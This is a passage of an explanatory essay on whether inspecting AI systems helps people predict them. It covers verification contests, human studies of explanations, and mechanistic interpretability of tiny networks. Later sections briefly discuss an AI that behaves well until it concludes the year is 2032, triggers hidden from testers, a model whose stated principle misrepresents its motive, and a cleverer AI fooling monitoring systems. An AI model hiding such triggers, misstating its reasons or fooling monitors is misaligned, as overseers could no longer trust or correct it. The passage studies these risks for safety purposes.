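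Newer tools first calculate limits on what each unit can produce. In the two-unit network, each unit gives between 0 and 2 when x is between −2 and 2, so the sum is at most 4. This limit is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 3. A tool can then split the range of x at 0. In each half, one unit is always off and the other gives at most 2, which completes the proof. In a large network, the splitting may take too long, and the tool stops without a proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. A sound verifier's proofs are correct if it works as designed, but an incomplete one cannot always find a proof.

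Researchers have compared these tools in an annual contest since 2020. The 2026 results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94 per cent. Some of its results were:

| Network | Number of weights | What the tool had to check | Answered |
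|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | two safety properties over every state in a bounded range | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice given over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to given images | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | tiny changes to given images | 160 of 200 |
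| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to pixels in given images | 18 of 18 |

Tools for checking the ACAS Xu networks have improved much since the original checks, which took between seconds and days and sometimes never finished. In 2026 three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 47. This is a practical success for white-box methods, because testing individual points cannot prove that a property holds across a continuous range of inputs.

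The size of the largest network is a poor guide to what people can verify. For VGG16, the tools proved only that certain changes to the pixels of 18 chosen images would not change the network's answer, so we still don't know how it will classify any other photograph. Proofs about every state a system could be in, which are closer to what a safety reviewer wants, covered networks with a few thousand weights. VGG16 was already in the 2025 contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

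The type of network matters too. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are difficult to verify, so the designers of the vision transformers in the table made them shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 weights. Even so, the winner settled only 61.5 per cent of the questions about them. A lower-ranked tool reported proofs for all 200, but this test was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly claimed a proof. The team that proposed the questions, which also develops α,β-CROWN, had removed most of the cases in which the property was false.

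The teams in the contest vote on which sets of questions count in the main track, and the people who write the questions choose ones that might be answerable within the time limit. The 94 per cent figure therefore does not mean that people can verify most of what they want to know about networks.

For language models, the results so far cover parts of the computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The proofs set limits on how it can change near a few sample texts, but they do not establish what the model will write.

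Designers can aim for networks that are easier to verify, because two networks with exactly the same behaviour can differ in how hard they are to check. One set of contest questions came from a program that makes a network harder to check without changing its behaviour. Some training methods make networks easier to check, but they also make them less accurate. In one series of image classifiers, a network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's brightness range was right on 83.5 per cent of ordinary images. Verifiers could prove that it was right, and would stay right under any such change, for 66 per cent. Training the same design to resist changes four times as large reduced these figures to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

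### Questions that simpler models make easier

In 2020 Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer the same questions about different types of model. Suppose a bank's model decides on loans from yes-or-no answers, and a rejected applicant asks how few answers would have to change for approval. If the model is a decision tree, a reviewer can look at each end point that grants the loan, count how many of the applicant's answers conflict with the path to it, and take the lowest count. If it is a linear model, the reviewer can change answers one at a time, starting with the changes that raise the score most, until the score is high enough. Both methods are fast even when the model is large. For ReLU networks, the question is NP-complete.

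This supports the view that simple models are easier to review, but no type of model is best for every question. The applicant might instead ask for the smallest set of their answers that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other answers are. Finding that set is easy for a linear model, because the reviewer can pick the answers that count most heavily against the applicant, but it is NP-complete for a decision tree. If the applicant has answered only half the form, counting the ways to complete it that would lead to a loan is easy for a tree and hard for a linear model.

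Reviewers need to decide what they want to know before they choose a model they can analyse. A clerk who can follow every step of a decision tree may still be unable to say which few facts settled the case.

### AI that comes with a proof

If people cannot check every program, they could run only those that come with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro argued for this in 2023. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a three-part framework: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. Reviewers would not need to understand how the AI works, and another AI could help find the proof.

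The busy beaver proof shows that this division of labour is possible in mathematics. It has more than 27,000 lines of Coq code, but someone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. Coq checks each step, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the other lines.

Most network verifiers do not yet offer this. In the 2026 contest, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none that the organisers detected. But the organisers can usually detect a false report that a property holds only if another tool finds an input that violates the property. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

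Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model of the world it uses. In one set of contest questions, for example, the tools had to prove that a controller would keep a small drone stable. To make the problem manageable, the question designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a network trained to approximate them. α,β-CROWN answered all 80 questions, but its proofs are about the approximation, so they do not apply to a real drone that has a bent propeller or flies in a gust that the approximation leaves out.

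A defender could reply that the model of the world can be deliberately pessimistic. If it allows for stronger winds and worse sensors than the drone will ever have, the proof still holds when the details are wrong. Engineers already design bridges with such margins. But the model covers a fault such as a bent propeller only if someone thought of it, and a model that allows for everything may leave no useful action that anyone can prove safe. The objection is weaker for claims that are only about software, such as that a program never writes to a certain file, because the description of the computer can be close to exact, though it still has to match the machine that runs the program.

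Stating the requirement can be as difficult as modelling the world. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that verification methods either are hard to scale to modern networks or mostly work where people can state precisely what counts as correct. Another set of contest questions tested small networks that classify sentences, including one that detects when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, researchers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn them all into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. The tools then had to prove that the network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. They proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a failure in the other 662. Even with a proof, someone could ask the question in words that the language model places outside the box. For a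 motive such as wanting to keep people in control, researchers would first have to find a precise definition that covers situations they have not thought of.

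## Whether people who see a system's workings predict it better

Reviewers who cannot prove what a system will do may still guess well after reading its workings. Some researchers have tested this by showing a model's workings to one group of people but not another, then comparing how well each group predicts the model's behaviour. Others have tested the same people before and after they read an explanation of a model.

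### Pricing flats with a visible formula

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. One version of the model had only two inputs, and its estimate was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Another version added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

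Some participants saw the numbers in the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test flats. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten example flats and then twelve new ones. For each new flat, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, as advocates of simple models would expect. But people who could see the eight-input formula guessed worse than everyone else, including those who had seen no formula and had only the examples to go on.

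Seeing the simple formula did not help people use the model's advice. Participants priced ordinary flats better with a model than without one, but would have done better still by copying its price. Those who saw the two-input formula strayed from their model's prices about as much as those who had the hidden eight-input model. They rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but that difference did not reappear in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants.

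The researchers made up the last flat in the test, giving it one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula ignores the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not, even though their screens showed the $350,000 per bathroom that caused the error. The second experiment had the same result.

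### Why the visible formula made the mistake harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they failed to notice the odd layout. They also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind, because participants gave their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still in view. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price. Those who did not know it seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. This mistake may have helped them give a more accurate final price.

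In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there would be a model. This time, people who saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as people who did not. They may have been more likely to notice the extra bathrooms because they had looked at each flat first.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation directly on 800 people. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. The experiment used only the two-input model and added a second odd flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning in red that these flats had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants again did worse on both flats if they saw the formula. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

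This fits the idea that people had too much to attend to, but a warning would help anyone who had missed the bathrooms, whatever the reason. The formula also had only three numbers, which is not much to take in. People may instead have been busy checking the sum. In either case, they understood the model better but were less likely to notice that it was wrong.

Visible workings did not always do harm in later studies. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see inside a model made errors about 6 per cent smaller than people who could not, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) tested explanations of a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. The most detailed explanations helped people with hard questions but not the hardest ones, and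 people found them complicated. One participant wrote that the AI was "often wrong but still convincing" after seeing moderately detailed explanations.

### Explanations of networks that are too big to read

Researchers can't show people a large neural network the way they showed the price formula, so people usually get an explanation of some of its outputs instead. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of network. One kind judged whether a film review was positive, and the other used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

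The students predicted a network's answers, saw explanations, and then predicted those answers again. In some tests, the inputs were new and the explanations covered other examples. In others, each input was an altered version of one that had been explained. The researchers chose inputs on which the network was wrong half the time, so students could not succeed by working out the right answer themselves.

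Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the system's answers about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. A method called LIME, which lists the inputs that counted most towards an answer and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on incomes by 11.25 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20), but on reviews by only 1 point. Another method, which showed the stored example the network treated as most similar, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (interval about 1 to 18) but did not help with new inputs.

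None of the other methods had a clear effect, nor did a combination of four methods. The paper makes 20 such comparisons, so even if no explanation helped, about one result would look as clear as these two by chance. With so few students, the study could also have missed real benefits.

An accurate explanation may be no use for prediction if it doesn't apply to the new case. In one example, a network had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and one method explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make a positive rating very likely. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied. After students saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 predictions about the altered review were correct.

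The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they rated highly. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but on the income data they raised the students' accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

### Reading a language model's own account

Language models can explain their answers in plain English, which is much easier to read than a list of weights. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

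Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Hong and Roth count this as a modest benefit, though a gain of two percentage points could easily be chance in a study of this size. Some of the added confidence may have come from looking at a question twice. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the second question, but sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

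In a safety review, it is dangerous for reviewers to become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example, who were 94.7 per cent confident after clean tests, read the AI's explanations and feel surer. If the explanations haven't made them better at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, their confidence should stay at 94.7 per cent.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can misread this too. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the reasoning that two models wrote for school maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed one had mattered. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four sentences had mattered.

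Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. A scientific background, familiarity with AI and extra time on a question made no detectable difference. Even when at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40 per cent of the time.

In one problem, a runner does 60-metre sprints, and the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. This statement depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although a reader might expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gives the distance. This is a demanding test of whether people know how a model uses its text, but it does not measure whether they can predict its answers. The models solved every problem correctly, so anyone who did the sum could have predicted the result.

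### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have one language model predict another. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted each original model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two facts.

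Explanations raised accuracy for every one of the 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. The researchers also calculated how much of the possible improvement this was:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. When the researchers swapped a model's explanation for one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, about nine-tenths of the benefit remained. Mayne and colleagues take the lost tenth as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit evidently came from having any sensible reason for the answer.

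Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle was the model's motive would have predicted that it would drive on again. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where they achieved 6 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 43 per cent on questions about diabetes.

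*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less benefit when it tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The ordinary explanations of two models helped none of the five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Hase and Bansal's clearest result for a single kind of data also came from a table, so explanations may be more useful when a few listed facts determine the answer.

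Language models may also be poor substitutes for human readers. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points, a stronger AI judge's by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30. On the questions that people answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time.

One reason may be that a language model can often do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases that the classifier got wrong half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50 per cent. On several datasets, predictors scored more than 70 per cent knowing only the classifier's task and the names of the categories, so they must have matched the classifier on at least 40 per cent of its mistakes.

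Explanations changed predictions very little. For a classifier that sorted people into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation linked dentists to teeth and dental degrees, while another listed professors and scholarship as signs that someone was not a dentist. Predictors did equally well with both methods. When the researchers hid the category names to stop predictors from solving the task directly, the most successful explanation was one that revealed the names.

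### What a specialist might do with the same information

These experiments can show whether an explanation helps someone who spends a few minutes with it. The human participants were online workers, students and volunteers. None had weeks to study one system, and none had software for examining its internals. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that results might differ for data scientists or experts in a field. Specialists who search models for planted motives work under very different conditions.

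Most of the questions also had only two possible answers and resembled cases people had already seen. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations, deliberately uses less familiar cases, because people can often predict familiar ones from known answers without understanding the model. An AI's first chance to escape human control would be much less familiar than a patient whose record differs in two facts.

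The flat-pricing experiments include one clear success for inspection. To design their odd flats, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the formula that it valued each bathroom at $350,000, whatever else the flat had, and worked out which layouts it would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. They had time, were looking for a failure, and knew enough about flats to recognise one. Hundreds of participants saw the same figure and still priced such a flat too high.

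## Very small networks that researchers tried to understand completely

Inspection is most likely to succeed when specialists spend months on one small neural network that does one well-defined task. Several teams have tried this with mathematical tasks. Anyone can work out the right answer to such a task, so the teams could check their explanations against what the networks did.

### Two ways to add on a clock

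The best-known case is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do clock arithmetic and studied in 2023. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. The network was trained on sums like this with a larger clock. The researchers found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the sines and cosines of two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network does this on several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, and gives the answer that fits best across all of them.

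Nanda and colleagues supported this explanation with ablations and used it to follow the network through training. The network memorised its training sums early and became good at new ones only much later, apparently all at once. Measurements of its internals showed the circular method developing well before scores on new sums rose, so inspection could reveal the coming change before tests did.

In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that do these sums in another way. Such a network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5, that point lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 9 and 3, the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza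 and the earlier one the Clock. Modest changes to a network's design could determine which one it learned, and some networks used several methods side by side.

The Clock and Pizza methods both give the right answer to nearly every sum. Someone who assumed that a newly trained network used the Clock could therefore predict its answers and still be wrong about how it reached them. The mistake would matter when predicting finer details, such as the sums on which the network's confidence is lowest, because the Pizza gives a weaker signal when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

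### Several explanations for one network

Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to output the result of combining two members of a group. They concluded that the networks represent each member as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and instead explained them as sorting rearrangements into classes, for example by where one particular card ends up.

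Later that year Wilson Wu and others found structure in these networks that both explanations had missed, and gave a fuller account that partly united them. To check their account, they used it to prove a minimum level for a network's accuracy. They could not get a useful proof from either of the earlier explanations. Both earlier teams were skilled and had full access to small networks with a single known task, yet each published an incomplete account.

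Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation. They trained tiny networks on simple logical functions and searched systematically for explanations instead of stopping at the first that worked. They found many subsets of a network's parts that each reproduced its behaviour, and more than one way to interpret the same subset.

Rival explanations of a network can all be useful if they make the same predictions, but they may agree only on familiar inputs. Suppose a network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A reviewer might describe it with the formula ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), or with ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1). The formulas agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but if both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A reviewer who had checked the network only on those four combinations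 could not tell which formula, if either, predicts its output when both inputs are 0.5.

### A network with ten weights

*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to work out a network's behaviour from its weights, published it as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on a family of networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

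These networks read a list of numbers one at a time and update a few hidden values after each. For each update, a network multiplies the old hidden values by one set of weights and the new number by another, adds the results, and applies ReLU. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the hidden values into one score for each position in the list. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with d hidden values and a list of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights. ARC has analysed networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights, for lists of two, three and ten numbers respectively.

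The second-largest number in a list of two is the smaller one. ARC designed a 10-weight network by hand that always finds it, with every weight set to 1 or −1. If the list is 5 and then 3, the hidden values are 5 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. For any two numbers x and y, the final hidden values are ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y), and the scores are y − x and x − y.

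The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy. The second position's score minus the first's always equals px − qy, where p and q are positive. This difference should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. The values of p and q depend on which hidden units are on, which gives six cases. In four of them, any imbalance between p and q favours the right answer, so the network never makes a mistake. The other two cases arise when x and y are fairly close, and there the network is reliable only if p and q are almost equal. ARC found that they match to within about one part in 2,048.

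The error rate follows from geometry. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as a point on a graph, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical. The network's answer should change on the diagonal, where x equals y, but it changes where px equals qy, on a line tilted away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The points it gets wrong lie between these lines in two thin wedges, one on each side of the centre, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the numbers independently from a standard bell curve, which spreads the points evenly in all directions. A full turn is 2π radians, so the wedges contain about 1 in 2π × 2,048 of the points, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

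The calculation also shows which inputs the network gets wrong. If p were 1 + 1/2,048 and q were 1, for example, the network would fail on 1 and 1.0003 but succeed on 1 and 1.001. By reading the weights, a person can correctly predict where the network fails and how often, even for inputs that nobody has tried, which is what advocates of inspection hope for.

### What counts as full understanding

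People can easily think they understand a network when they don't, so ARC uses two measurable tests. Both use an explanation of the network to estimate its performance from its structure, instead of running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate.

One test compares such an estimate with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. For the same amount of computing, the estimate's mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true value) should be no greater than sampling's. For the 10-weight network, ARC's estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

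The stricter test counts surprises in bits. A yes-or-no result that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit. To explain the 10-weight network, ARC checked the signs of ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, for 14 bits. It compared p with q in the four easy cases, for another 4 bits, and found that they matched to one part in 2^11 in the two difficult cases, for 22 more and a total of 40. ARC regards a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to arrive at the network. It thinks 40 plausibly meets the standard, since training probably had to make p and q almost equal.

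This test stops people from passing off a long list of checks as an explanation. ARC went through the smallest network's six cases one at a time, which was reasonable for so few, but the number of cases grows exponentially with a network's depth. A case-by-case account of a deep network would soon contain more surprises than the weights contain bits, and would take far longer than sampling.

The 32-weight network, which is right 98.5 per cent of the time, already has too many cases for this approach to count. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle many cases at once. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than they are about the smallest one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

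### The network with 432 weights

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units, takes in ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into it but did not fully understand it.

The researchers did work out what five of the hidden units do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. If the list begins 3, 7, 5, the first unit holds 3 after the 7 arrives and 7 after the 5, while the second holds 4 and then 0. A third unit holds the gap between the maximum so far and the latest number, which is 2 after the 5.

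The remaining two units do a similar calculation but leave out one earlier number. After 3, 7, 5, one of them leaves out the 7, takes the maximum of the rest, 5, and subtracts the latest number, also 5, so it holds 0. These maximums help with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is right 99 per cent of the time.

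The hand-built network shows a good way to do the task, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in it. Most of the other 11 hidden units in the trained network are densely connected to each other. The descriptions of the five units are also only approximate, and ARC had no way to account for the errors, which grow as the units become more complicated. It therefore could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

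Knowing the network's general method is enough for many purposes. But the method explains why the network succeeds, and a safety reviewer mostly needs to know about the 4.7 per cent of cases in which it fails. It is also hard to estimate the network's accuracy better by inspection than by sampling. A computer can run 10,000 random lists through the network almost at once, which would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 of a percentage point.

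ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggested testing a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

Two readers soon posted attempts. One described four of the hidden units with a formula that used the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in those units' activations, but the reader had not examined ten other units and called the result far from a complete explanation.

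The other reader set all the numbers except the two largest to zero and found that the network was then always right, which suggests that the smaller numbers interfere and cause its mistakes. Switching off almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy. The reader then worked out which units are on at each step after the two largest numbers arrive, and combined the steps into a simple linear calculation for each pair of positions. When someone asked for an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights, the reader posted more analysis but was not sure it answered the request.

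The challenge still appears to be open. Later in 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described designing good methods of this kind for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully must first be able to understand networks like AlgZoo's. This is a strong argument against claims of complete understanding, but not against partial understanding, which ARC notes could have practical benefits.

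### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof tests an explanation more strictly than an estimate does, because a proof has to hold for every input it covers. If a network picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a computer could prove how accurate it is by trying all 16,777,216 possible lists. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs for small transformers trained on tasks like this, using facts about how the networks work to replace some of the checking. They compared many proof strategies across many trained networks and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations truer to the network let them prove a higher minimum accuracy.

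They also found that small errors with no pattern add up, which is a serious obstacle to proofs. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.5, and an explanation leaves out 100 small terms that each raise or lower this lead by 0.01. If the terms are unrelated, most cancel out and together they typically change the lead by about 0.1, so the network is still right. But unless the proof can show that they cancel, it has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead at once, by a total of 1, so it fails even though the network works. With a million such terms, the worst case is 1,000 times the typical one, so the problem gets worse as networks grow.

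ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid this by treating leftover terms as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. That makes them more practical than proofs for large networks, but they can be wrong. The busy beaver researchers gave the same warning about similar estimates.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

Sampling estimates the accuracy of small networks well, but it reveals very little about rare failures, which is a reason to look for other methods. Suppose an AI passes 10,000 tests without a fault. If its true failure rate were 0.03 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, so testers cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tests without a fault.

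A failure that is very rare in tests may also become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of an AI that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable system might notice other details that don't fit. In a clearer example from cryptography, a program misbehaves only when a scrambled version of its input begins with a long string of zeros, and nobody knows a quick way to find such an input. Someone who looked inside the program might still notice the branch that causes the misbehaviour and remove it.

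The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses simple arithmetic to show how much knowing a system's structure can reduce the sampling needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, and testers would need roughly 10^18 samples to measure it directly. If they know about the three conditions, they can estimate the chance of each one separately, using about three million samples in total.

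The estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third are always true whenever the first is, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. In Hilton's example, three parts of the network might each check for a different sign that it is 2032. The signs would be unrelated in articles that testers had filled with random details, but in 2032 they would all appear together. Hilton therefore wants to use the estimate as a warning. Testers would need only a range of possible articles in which one that convinces the AI it is 2032 has some small chance of appearing, and would not have to produce that article. If the method detected that chance, developers could train the AI until the chance was gone.

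Any such estimate also needs an exact definition of a catastrophe. ARC suggests that other AI systems could examine an AI's outputs and label the catastrophic ones, but acknowledges that a cleverer AI might fool them. If that happened, an estimate that matched their labels would still be wrong about the danger.

### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC reported its clearest success in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The weights were random, as they are before training. The task was to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from a bell curve, without running the network on any of them.

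For a single unit, the average output can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, adds them, and applies ReLU. If both inputs are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, their weighted sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The average of ReLU over that curve is 5 divided by the square root of 2π, or about 1.995. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.03.

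In later layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and they depend on each other. Wu and colleagues therefore summarise each layer's activations using statistics called cumulants, and calculate how the weights transform them into the cumulants of the next layer. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants describe how much the activations vary and how far they vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate when the network is wide enough, but takes more computing.

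The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose units apply a polynomial, but they tested the method on ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

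These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the center has not seriously tried to make it fast on real hardware.

The method's advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their four-layer networks so that the average output was the probability of a value passing a high threshold. They could then estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. A tester who ran that many samples would see no such event about 99 times out of 100, and would then estimate the probability as zero.

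In these experiments, people used only the weights to learn about behaviour they had never observed, as the case for inspection requires. But they did not need to understand the networks. ARC expects that the explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce an estimate. Reviewers would see only that estimate, whereas a different hope for inspection is that they could read a system and recognise its motives.

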